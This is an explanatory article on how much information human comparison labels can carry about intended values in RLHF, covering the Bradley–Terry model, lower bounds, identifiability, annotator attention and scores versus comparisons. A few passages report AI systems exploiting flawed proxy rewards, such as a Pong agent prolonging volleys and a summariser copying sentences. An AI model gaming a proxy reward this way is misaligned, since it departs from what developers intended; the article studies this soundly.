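# Information-theoretic limits on how much human feedback can specify intended values

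## Reward functions, comparison labels and lower bounds

AI developers convey much of what they want from a system through small human judgments. A person compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. A program uses many of these comparisons to fit a rule that scores answers, and the developers train the AI to score well on it. Information-theoretic limits on human feedback are theorems about how many such comparisons it takes to single out what people want, whatever method turns the comparisons into a rule.

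A modest number of human comparisons is sometimes enough to teach a model an intended behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports training a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this as about 900 bits of feedback, and adds that a reward function staff spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. Training a model to summarise text took 60,000 judgments in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), and the model mostly learned to copy sentences from the original, because the people judging liked copied sentences more than the researchers did. Neither figure shows how close the project came to the smallest number that could have worked. Finding that number takes a different kind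 of argument, which requires defining some terms.

### From labels to a proxy reward

A reward function assigns each outcome or answer a number for how good it is. The intended reward is the one that expresses what people want. Nobody can write it down for a task like "be a helpful assistant", so developers collect labels instead. A label is one human judgment, usually of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of turning labels into behaviour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps.

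The first step is to collect feedback. In the robot experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and spent three to five seconds on each pair. For a chatbot, each pair is two replies to the same prompt.

Next, engineers train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a numerical score, until its scores predict the labels. For language models, they often take an already trained model and replace its last layer with a part that outputs a single score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

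The last step is reinforcement learning: the AI produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The fitted reward model is a proxy reward, learned from labels and optimised in place of the intended reward. The two can differ. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start of training, one agent's proxy reward captured only part of the video game Pong. The agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so a single volley could go on indefinitely. Gathering new labels during training helped, and developers now commonly repeat the three steps. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the AI directly on the labels, but they still learn about the intended reward from the same labels, so limits on what labels can convey also apply to them.

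### The Bradley–Terry model

People are not perfectly consistent, and the same person may judge the same pair differently on two days. Any calculation about the number of labels therefore needs an assumption about how labels depend on rewards. Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(a) and r(b) for the intended rewards of two answers and g = r(a) − r(b) for the reward gap between them. Then

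P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

The log-odds of preferring answer a equal the reward gap. At a gap of 0, people are equally likely to pick either answer. At a gap of 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so people pick the better answer about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a gap of 2 and to above 99% at a gap of 5.

The formula depends only on the gaps between rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change the labels. The noise sets the unit of reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the labels as making people more consistent.

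*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen justifications for this curve. One of them, from 1955, requires odds to multiply along a chain. If people prefer a to b at 2.7 to 1, and b to c at 2.7 to 1, they must prefer a to c at about 7.4 to 1, which is the 88% above. The main alternative uses a curve from the normal distribution, and in practice the two usually fit almost equally well.

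So the exact shape of the curve probably matters little. The assumption that errors vanish as the gap grows is a stronger one. Christiano and colleagues did not make it about their own contractors. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers agreement at a gap of 1 to about 71% and caps it at 95% however large the gap. The model also fails when preferences are circular, since no set of rewards can fit them.

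### Measuring information with two coins

Suppose one coin lands heads 75% of the time and another 25%. Someone picks one at random and flips it, and an observer tries to work out from the result which coin it is. A comparison label is much like one of these flips, except that the observer is trying to work out which answer is better. A 75–25 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1 in one direction or the other.

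Entropy measures the observer's uncertainty. For a question with two possible answers, of probability p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Before the first flip, both coins are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the flip comes up heads, the probability of the heads-leaning coin rises to 75% and the entropy drops to 0.81 bits. Tails does the same for the tails-leaning coin. One flip removes 0.19 bits of uncertainty on average, and this reduction is the mutual information between the coin and the flip. (Papers that use natural logarithms report these quantities in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.) The flip has a full bit of entropy because heads and tails are equally likely overall, but less than a fifth of that bit is information about which coin was flipped.

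Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily data from one probability distribution can be told from data from another. Suppose an observer flips one of two equally likely coins, one that lands heads three times in four and one that lands heads one time in four. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-leaning coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. If the coin is the heads-leaning one, the base-2 logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.79 per flip, which is the KL divergence between the coins in bits. Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman (2010) note in *Minimax Theory* that KL divergence adds across independent observations, so ten flips give 7.9 bits. The mutual information between the flips and the coin's identity, however, can never exceed one bit, because that is all the observer lacked at the start.

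In the last step of RLHF, developers also use KL divergence to limit how far the AI's distribution of answers can move from its starting distribution, because an AI that moves far tends to exploit flaws in the proxy reward. The letter B denotes this limit, called the KL budget.

Most of the theory also relies on the data processing inequality, which means that processing data cannot add information about its source. If an observer averages the flips, plots them or feeds them to a neural network, the result contains no more information about the coin than the flips did. Scarlett, in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, gives the version for KL divergence, in which applying the same processing to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart.

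In RLHF, the source is the intended reward. It shapes the labels, the labels shape the proxy reward, and the proxy reward shapes the trained system. Because each stage depends on the intended reward only through the stage before it, the trained system cannot carry more information about the intended reward than the labels do. A larger reward model or a longer training run may extract more of that information, but it cannot increase the amount the labels contain.

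However, this chain omits the information a language model gets from pretraining on a large amount of human writing, some of which concerns what people like. The theory can account for this by starting with less uncertainty about the intended reward. The inequality then limits what the labels add.

### What a lower bound is

To prove an upper bound on the number of labels needed, a researcher describes a method and shows that it succeeds with that many. A lower bound requires a proof that no method can succeed with fewer, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

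Ranking ten answers from best to worst shows the difference between an upper and a lower bound. In this example, a perfectly consistent person compares two answers at a time. One method keeps a sorted list and inserts each new answer by comparing it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. This never takes more than 25 comparisons, so 25 is an upper bound. The lower bound comes from counting the possible orders. Ten answers have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 21 yes/no replies can form only 2²¹, or 2,097,152, different sequences. With 21 comparisons, at least two orders would produce the same sequence of replies, and the method could not tell them apart. Every method therefore needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case.

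The same argument works for rewards. Let M be the number of candidate reward functions and n the number of labels. With yes/no labels there are at most 2ⁿ possible records, even if each question depends on the earlier replies. If M is larger than 2ⁿ, two candidates share a record, and any method that reads the record must get one of them wrong. Telling M rewards apart with certainty therefore takes at least log₂ M labels in the worst case. For a million candidates that is 20 labels. Run in the other direction, the 900 comparisons behind the backflip could separate at most 2⁹⁰⁰ candidates, roughly a 1 followed by 271 zeros. (Strictly the ceiling is higher, because evaluators could also mark two clips as equally good.)

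This counting bound nearly always overstates how much labels can specify, because it is reached only when every question splits the remaining candidates in half. Random questions are much less efficient. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), ranking K answers takes around K² log K comparisons when the pairs are random and K log K when they are chosen well. The bound also assumes replies without error. Under the Bradley–Terry model, any reward function could produce any set of replies, so no number of labels can identify the right one with certainty, and a bound for noisy replies needs a weaker criterion.

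### Minimax risk and sample complexity

The usual replacement is to ask how small an error a method can guarantee. Fix a class of possible reward functions and a way of measuring the distance between an estimated reward and the intended one. For any method, find the reward function in the class on which its average error is largest. The minimax risk is the smallest value of this worst-case error that any method can achieve with n labels. In symbols, following Lafferty and colleagues,

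Rₙ = inf over methods of ( sup over rewards in the class of the expected error ).

Minimax risk is defined by the worst case because a method that ignores the labels and always outputs the same reward function makes no error when that function happens to be the intended one, and a fair definition should not reward that luck. However, the reward functions that force a high minimax risk may look nothing like what people want, in which case real labels identify the intended function more accurately than the theorem guarantees. How much this matters depends on how sensibly the researcher chose the class of reward functions.

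Sample complexity is the number of labels needed to reach a stated accuracy. Lafferty and colleagues define it as the smallest n at which the minimax risk falls to the target. In work on RLHF, it is more often the number needed to reach the target accuracy with a stated probability, such as 95%.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a typical upper bound. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. With n labels, the standard fitting method then finds the weights with an error of order √(d/n), measured along the directions in which the compared answers differ. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and keeping the same error with twice as many features takes about twice as many. A different method might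 still need far fewer labels. Only a lower bound of the same order would rule that out, and proving one for noisy labels takes more precise methods than counting.

### From chess ratings to RLHF theory

The statistics of paired comparison is almost a century old. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Louis Thurstone published his model of comparative judgment in 1927, and Ernst Zermelo published what became the Bradley–Terry model in 1928, in a study of chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. Computer scientists later studied ranking from noisy comparisons and "dueling bandits", problems in which a learner picks pairs to compare and is penalised for poor picks. Zhu and colleagues drew on both lines of work in 2023 for what they called a first step towards a theory of RLHF. Lower bounds for language models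 followed. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), two papers from 2025 proved that a learner can need exponentially many samples if its starting model almost never produces the best answer. The 2026 paper adds a bound on how fast the error can shrink when all the compared answers come from that starting model. Other work from 2026 treats information as the scarce resource. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a minimum for the mutual information between the intended reward and a proxy that is safe to optimise. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models each label as the output of a channel whose capacity is low because the evaluator's attention is limited. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, bound how much intended reward an AI can gain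 from n comparisons under a KL budget B, however its developers fit the proxy, and construct a method that comes close to the bound.

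## What it means to identify the intended reward

The number of labels a task needs depends on what counts as success. A proxy reward can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be badly wrong about how much worse one is than the other. It can also be right about most features of an answer and still lead an AI to choose a poor one. Theorems about human feedback use several standards of accuracy, so a label count proved for one may be far too low or too high for another.

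### Four standards of accuracy

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. One answer is correct and clear, another is correct but long-winded, and a third gives a dangerous dose. Let their intended rewards be 1, 0 and −10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the clear answer to the long-winded one 73% of the time, and prefer either of them to the dangerous one more than 99.99% of the time.

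A researcher could judge a proxy reward by how close its reward gaps are to the intended ones, how well it orders pairs of answers, how well it predicts new labels, or how much intended reward an AI loses by giving the answer the proxy scores highest. The table applies all four standards to four possible proxies.

| Proxy rewards (clear, long-winded, dangerous) | Largest error in a gap | Pairs in the right order | Largest error in a label probability | Reward lost by the top-scoring answer |
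|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 10, 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, −5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 0.7 points | 0 |
| 0, 0.2, −10 | 1.2 | 2 of 3 | 28 points | 1 |
| 1, −10, 0 | 20 | 2 of 3 | almost 100 points | 0 |

The last proxy confuses the long-winded answer with the dangerous one, yet an AI that always gives the top-scoring answer loses nothing by it.

Getting the gaps right is the most demanding standard. If every gap is within ε of its intended value, every predicted probability is within ε/4 of its intended value, because the Bradley–Terry curve is never steeper than 1/4. Any two answers that differ by more than ε in intended reward are in the right order, and the top-scoring answer is within ε of the best in intended reward. Meeting one of the other standards does not guarantee accurate gaps.

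Estimating the gap between two rewards takes more comparisons than ordering them. A majority vote over 11 comparisons puts the clear and long-winded answers in the right order 95% of the time, but estimating the gap between them to within half a unit, with the same confidence, takes about 80. The difference is much larger for the dangerous answer. A single comparison almost always shows that it is worse than the long-winded one. But if its reward were −5 instead of −10, it would still lose about 149 comparisons in 150, so ruling out −5 takes about 450 comparisons in which it never wins.

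That precision matters when the AI cannot be sure what its choices will produce. Suppose it can either give the long-winded answer for certain or use a method that yields the clear answer 85% of the time and the dangerous one 15% of the time. The second option has an average intended reward of −0.65, compared with 0 for the first. Under a proxy that scores the dangerous answer at −5, the second option averages +0.10, so an AI trained on that proxy would choose it.

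### What comparisons cannot reveal

Some errors remain no matter how many labels people provide. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test of whether such an error matters. It groups all the reward functions that would produce the same data, even in unlimited quantity. The data are good enough for a particular use if every reward function in the group leads to the same result.

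For Bradley–Terry labels on the answers to one prompt, the group contains the intended reward and every version of it with a constant added. Developers usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. These constants don't affect an AI's choice among answers to a single prompt, because they raise or lower all the scores equally. They matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a dataset.

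Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested six reward models on answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of answers that each model scored highest had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The ratings also fell for the three models trained only on comparisons. The per-prompt constants in these models' scores evidently held useful information, although the training objective does not constrain them. That information probably came from the way a network generalises from one prompt to another, which no theorem about labels guarantees.

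Comparing answers to different prompts would leave a single unknown constant for all prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, and argues that they have larger reward gaps on average, which makes the labels more consistent. But it is less clear what a person would mean by preferring a good poem to a correct tax calculation.

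Another option is to ask about answers one at a time. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which the noise varies between answers. Comparisons then leave the scale of rewards unknown as well as the constant, because doubling every reward and every noise level changes no label probability. They prove that asking whether each answer is above a low bar and whether it is above a high bar is enough to determine both the scale and the constant. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1 and the noise follows a normal curve. If 84% of judgments put an answer above the low bar and 50% put it above the high one, its average reward is 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. However, the bars must mean the same thing for every prompt. Fang and colleagues took their bars from other reward models and AI judges, so they did not test whether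 people can apply a bar consistently.

The scale of the rewards would be harder to recover if people were perfectly consistent. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of rewards, while comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal their sizes. If nobody ever made a mistake, the dangerous answer would lose every comparison whether its reward were −5 or −10. Only the rate at which people mistakenly choose it, which is low in both cases, distinguishes the two. This depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error would not reveal sizes in this way.

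A common way of building preference data loses the sizes of the reward gaps for a similar reason. Developers generate several answers, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with a rejected one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) derive what a Bradley–Terry fit learns when the judge never errs and the rejected answer is an independent draw. Up to a constant, an answer's fitted reward is the logarithm of the ratio between its chance of being the best of the group and its chance of appearing in a single draw. The fit ranks answers correctly, but the rewards it assigns depend on the size of the group. If the three medicine answers are equally likely, groups of two give gaps of 0.5 and 1.1 between neighbours in the ranking, and groups of four give 1.5 and 2.7. The intended gaps are 1 and 10, but the fit would be the same if the dangerous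 answer's reward were −1.

For systems that act over many steps, Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of everything that can happen in the training environment, but do not constrain the reward of anything else. An AI that later works in a different environment may encounter events whose reward the comparisons left undetermined.

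### When the fit converges but the choice stays bad

Zhu and colleagues' error bound, of order √(d/n), weights each direction by how much the compared answers differ along it, so an error in a direction that people rarely compare hardly counts. Their paper gives an example in which this weighting hides a serious mistake.

In the example, each answer's reward is the sum of the weights of its features. One feature is a factual error, with an intended weight of −1, and another is a worked example, with an intended weight of 0.1. Answer 1 has both features, answer 2 has only the factual error, answer 3 has neither, and answer 4 has only the worked example. Their rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so answer 4 is best. Of the n labels, n − 1 compare answers 1 and 2, which differ only in the worked example. Only the remaining label, which compares answers 2 and 3, provides evidence about factual errors.

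People wrongly prefer answer 2 to answer 3 about 27% of the time. When they do, the maximum-likelihood fit, which chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, normally gives factual errors a positive weight. A greedy policy, which always gives the top-scoring answer, then picks answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1. Zhu and colleagues halve the probability to allow for cases where the other labels are lopsided enough to disturb the fit, which gives an expected loss of at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13. They state this as at least 0.1 for every n above one. More labels do not help, because they all go to the other pair. The measured error still shrinks towards zero, because it multiplies the squared error in the weight on factual errors by 1/n.

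The design is artificial because one pair gets exactly one label, however large n becomes. If even 1% of the labels went to that pair, the fit would eventually get the sign right. The example proves that convergence in this measure does not guarantee a good choice, but it does not show how often real datasets are this unbalanced.

Zhu and colleagues fix the policy with a pessimistic method. It considers all the weights within the error bound around the fit, scores each policy by the lowest reward any of those weights gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. One label barely constrains the weight on factual errors, so answers 1 and 2 score badly. The other n − 1 labels constrain the weight on the worked example. With few labels the method may pick answer 3 and lose 0.1, but once there are enough labels to show that worked examples help, it picks answer 4. With high probability,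 the loss is at most of order 1/√n.

Pessimism works here because the comparisons cover the best answer well. They do so even though nobody compares it directly, because it differs from answer 3 in the same way that answer 1 differs from answer 2. Pessimism would miss the best answer if its merits depended on a rarely compared feature. The exact calculation is also impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest a limited KL budget B as a rough substitute, because it keeps the AI near answers that the data cover.

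### Recovering the whole reward function

A pessimistic method can ignore features that the best answer lacks. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) instead seek a reward function that is accurate everywhere, so that it remains useful if the environment changes. They call a reward function compatible if it reproduces people's preference probabilities for every possible pair of behaviours.

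The analysis first assumes that people never make mistakes. The AI acts for H steps, with k possible combinations of situation and action at each step. If a researcher must choose all the queries in advance, the worst case requires H·k(k − 1)/2 queries, enough to compare every pair at every step. If each query can depend on earlier replies, the task becomes sorting, which requires at least on the order of H·k·log₂ k queries. With one step and ten combinations, choosing in advance takes 45 queries, compared with the earlier lower bound of 22 for ranking ten answers.

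Drago and colleagues prove that, for some environments, omitting a single necessary query leaves an error as large as the maximum possible reward, which they call "arbitrarily large suboptimality". To see why, suppose people have said that both correct medicine answers are better than the dangerous one, but nobody has compared the correct answers with each other. If rewards range from 0 to 100, the replies fit rewards of 99, 1 and 0 and rewards of 1, 99 and 0 equally well. The error in the theorem is the distance between sets of compatible reward functions, though, and an AI's loss can be much smaller. If the missing query compares two mediocre answers, the AI can still choose the best one. Even asking every query recovers only the order of the answers, not the sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

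Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes make mistakes, and the sizes of the reward gaps become identifiable. A query basis is the smallest set of queries that could determine them. For a single step with k combinations, it is a set of k − 1 comparisons that link all the combinations, so that adding up gaps along the links gives the gap between any two. Each comparison needs many labels to estimate p, the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. The index of a basis is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its comparisons. It is at most 1/4, which it reaches when every comparison is evenly split.

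A basis with a low index requires many labels. For the three medicine answers, the best basis compares neighbours in the ranking. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.197 for the two correct answers and 0.000045 for the long-winded and dangerous ones, and the index is the smaller value. In the bound of Drago and colleagues, the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the index. The bound probably overstates this growth, since the standard large-sample formula for estimating log-odds gives the inverse of the index. Even by that formula, measuring the gap between the long-winded and dangerous answers takes more than 4,000 times as many labels as measuring the gap between the two correct ones to the same precision.

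Their simulations show a similar increase. In small random environments with three situations and three actions, raising the maximum reward from 1 to 5 increased the average number of rounds needed to find a near-optimal basis from 4,300 to about 191,000, though the five runs at the higher setting varied enormously.

### Margin and connectivity

Drago and colleagues conclude that researchers who want numerical rewards should compare behaviours with nearly equal rewards, and they suspect that this is a drawback of the Bradley–Terry model. Large gaps in reward help researchers who only need the ranking, because a fitted gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. Two behaviours with very different rewards can therefore be ranked correctly even if the fit is poor.

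Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this observation into a bound. They first show that standard training minimises the average KL divergence between the label probabilities in the data and those the fitted model predicts. Training therefore directly optimises label prediction on the kinds of pairs that people compared. Whether the model orders other pairs correctly depends on two further quantities.

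The first is the margin, which is the size of a reward gap. The second is connectivity, which measures coverage. Two reward functions are compared by dividing the average squared difference between their gaps on the training pairs by the variance of their difference on the test answers. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two reward functions in the class. It is low when two reward functions have almost the same gaps on the pairs people compared but differ on the test answers. In the example with factual errors, connectivity falls in proportion to 1/n.

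For any threshold t, the share of test pairs in the right order is, with high probability, at least

(share of test pairs with a gap of at least t) − constant × complexity / (t² × connectivity).

The complexity term grows with the size of the reward class and shrinks as labels accumulate. A high threshold reduces the second term but excludes more pairs from the first, and the bound holds for the threshold that gives the best result.

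Tests on synthetic data mostly agreed with the theory. Spreading the rewards out evenly without changing their order made the order easier to learn, especially with few labels. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but raising connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. Pukdee and colleagues also generated labels that no reward function could fit exactly. With these labels, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 2.8 points for labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model.

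The researchers then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

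SHP has the smallest margins but beats the two datasets that focus on safety, which fits its much higher connectivity. But the evidence is thin. It covers only four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite smaller margins and lower connectivity, and the test labels came from another reward model instead of people.

Developers cannot always increase margins and connectivity at the same time. Pukdee and colleagues find that generating more candidates per prompt in the best-of-several method widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the chosen answers cluster near the top and few comparisons involve middling ones. They recommend generating many candidates per prompt when labels are scarce and few when generating answers is the main expense.

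## How much information one label carries

A yes/no label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. It carries the full bit only if both values are equally likely in advance and the label leaves no doubt about which is correct. Human labels usually carry much less. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label comparing two answers with a reward gap of 1 carries less than a fifth of a bit.

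### Bits per label under the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose a learner knows that the rewards of two answers differ by g but has no idea which answer is better. The reward gap r(a) − r(b) is then equally likely to be +g or −g, and the label is equally likely to favour a or b, so its entropy is 1 bit. As with the two coins, part of that bit is noise. Even someone who knew the direction of the gap could not predict the label perfectly, because people pick the better answer only with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The uncertainty that remains is H(p), and the mutual information between the direction and the label is the difference:

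information per label = 1 − H(p) bits.

| Reward gap g | How often people pick the better answer | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 |

For small gaps the information is close to 0.18g² bits, so halving the gap leaves about a quarter of the information.

Prior knowledge lowers these figures. If the learner is already 90% sure which answer is better, a label at a gap of 1 carries only 0.06 bits on average. Carelessness lowers them too. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed about their contractors, a label carries 0.13 bits at a gap of 1 and at most 0.71 bits at any gap.

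Repeated labels on the same pair also carry overlapping information. The 11 comparisons used earlier to order the clear and long-winded medicine answers carry 0.16 bits each, or 1.8 bits in total, although the learner needed only one bit to order them. The sum of the bits in separate labels is therefore an upper bound on the information they provide together.

### Randomness and attention

Every label in the table has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, even those that carry almost no information. A label can be unpredictable simply because the person guessed.

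Xing builds this into a model of the annotator. The log-odds of preferring answer a are

η + β × (reward gap).

The attention multiplier β, which is zero or more, measures how strongly the reward gap affects the choice. The default η represents tendencies unrelated to the gap, such as picking whichever answer comes first. Setting β to 1 and η to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. If both are 0, the label is a fair coin flip, which has the maximum entropy of 1 bit but carries no information about reward.

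The form of the model comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which examining evidence takes effort. An evaluator decides how closely to look by weighing the benefit of a better choice against a penalty κ for each unit of information. The best strategy is a logistic function of the payoff difference divided by κ, so β = 1/κ. Xing treats this result as motivation for the model rather than proof, because it describes choices once the evidence is fixed, not choices averaged over everything the evaluator might have found.

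An even split between annotators can therefore arise because two summaries are equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or because one has a flaw that few annotators check for, such as an invented quotation, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". If the reward gap is 5 but β is 0.1, people pick the better summary 62% of the time, the same rate as at a gap of 0.5 with full attention. A Bradley–Terry fit would score the invented quotation as a minor flaw, and it is generally impossible to tell from the labels alone that the flaw is more serious.

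When attention is weak, the mutual information between the reward gap and the label is approximately

½ × q₀(1 − q₀) × β² × (variance of the reward gap) nats,

where q₀ is the probability of choosing answer a when the rewards are equal. The information thus falls with the square of β. At a gap of plus or minus 2 with no default, a label carries 0.47 bits if β is 1, 0.16 if β is ½, 0.04 if β is ¼ and 0.01 if β is ⅛. The drop at each halving approaches a factor of four. Strong defaults also waste labels. If people choose the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, q₀(1 − q₀) falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and a weakly attended label carries about a third as much information.

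This complicates the common practice of saving labels by asking about the pairs whose labels are hardest to predict. Some of those pairs are close, and others are hidden. More labels of the same kind add very little on a hidden pair, but giving labelers more time or a fact-checking tool might raise β.

### Fisher information and the size of a gap

The table above concerns which answer is better when the size of the gap is known. Estimating the size calls for a different measure, Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the label's distribution is to a small change in an unknown quantity. With n labels, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√(n × Fisher information). If β and η are known, Xing gives the Fisher information in one label about the reward gap as

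β²q(1 − q),

where q is the probability of choosing answer a. It cannot exceed β²/4, the value at an even split. For β = 1 and no default, it is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5.

As the gap grows, these values fall and the bits in the table rise. Large gaps are therefore better for learning a ranking, and near-ties are better for estimating numerical rewards.

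Weak attention makes both worse. If β is ½, even a researcher who knows β needs about 260 labels, instead of 80, to estimate a gap of 1 to within half a unit with 95% confidence.

Xing measured these quantities in a visual task with known right answers, using data from Tavares, Perona and Rangel. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. On average, a choice carried 0.33 bits about the difference between the bars, including its direction, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. At every size, the better bar was on the left about as often as on the right, so a single choice of left or right didn't indicate the size. Response times carried more information about the size, 0.035 bits, because people took an average of 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest differences.

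The participants also varied widely. The log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 per level of difference for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. If the bars differ by one level and each is equally likely to be better, the least sensitive person's choice carries 0.04 bits and the most sensitive person's carries 0.66, about 19 times as much. Counting labels without considering who gave them can therefore be very misleading, although judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, and part of the variation probably reflects eyesight and effort.

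### From agreement to accuracy

Developers seldom know how often annotators are right, since they would need to know the right answers. They can measure how often two annotators agree, but agreement is lower than accuracy when annotators err independently. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer with probability a. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = ½ × (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)).

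If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, each is right about 84% of the time, and a label carries 0.36 bits. Mistaking the 73% for accuracy would give 0.16 bits, and a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 1 instead of about 1.65.

The conversion assumes that one answer in each pair is better, which fails when annotators want different things. It also assumes that both annotators are equally accurate. The agreement rate alone can't show whether they are, since an annotator who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 76% of the time would also agree on 73% of pairs. If one of the two is a researcher whose judgment defines the intended answer, the agreement rate is the other's accuracy and needs no conversion.

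Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose both annotators make the same mistake on 10% of pairs, and their errors on the rest are independent. An overall agreement rate of 73% then implies an accuracy of only about 73%, or 0.17 bits per label. Treating the agreement rate as the accuracy would give nearly the right answer in this case, but only by coincidence.

Finally, the conversion treats all pairs as equally difficult. At the other extreme, annotators might always be right on 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%. Their agreement and accuracy would then both be 73% (the 46%, plus half of the 54%). A learner that could tell the easy pairs from the hard ones would get one bit per label on the easy pairs and nothing on the rest, an average of 0.46 bits, compared with 0.16 bits if it could not tell them apart. If annotators are equally accurate and their errors on each pair are independent,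 73% agreement implies between 0.36 and 0.46 bits per label for a learner that knows how difficult each pair is.

### Scores against comparisons

A score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, while a comparison can carry at most one. The data processing inequality also seems to prove that scores must be better, because subtracting two scores shows which item is higher, and the result cannot contain more information than the scores did.

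Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that this argument assumes people compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. If people compare more directly, a comparison is not a processed version of two scores, and the inequality does not apply. To test this, the researchers ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with 100 paid workers, and randomly assigned every worker to score items or to compare them. They then turned the scores into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

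The table uses figures from the later paper by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. The bits are calculated from the error rates, assuming that all pairs in a task are equally difficult.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Bits, comparing | Bits, scoring | Median seconds per task, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 0.67 | 0.34 | 98 / 181 |
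| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 31 / 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 0.34 | 0.28 | 84 / 144 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 0.28 | 0.13 | 66 / 134 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 316 / 525 |
| Relevance of search results | 31%* | 35%* | – | – | 105 / 185 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44%* | 42%* | – | – | 251 / 342 |

*Disagreement between workers, because these tasks had no known right answers.

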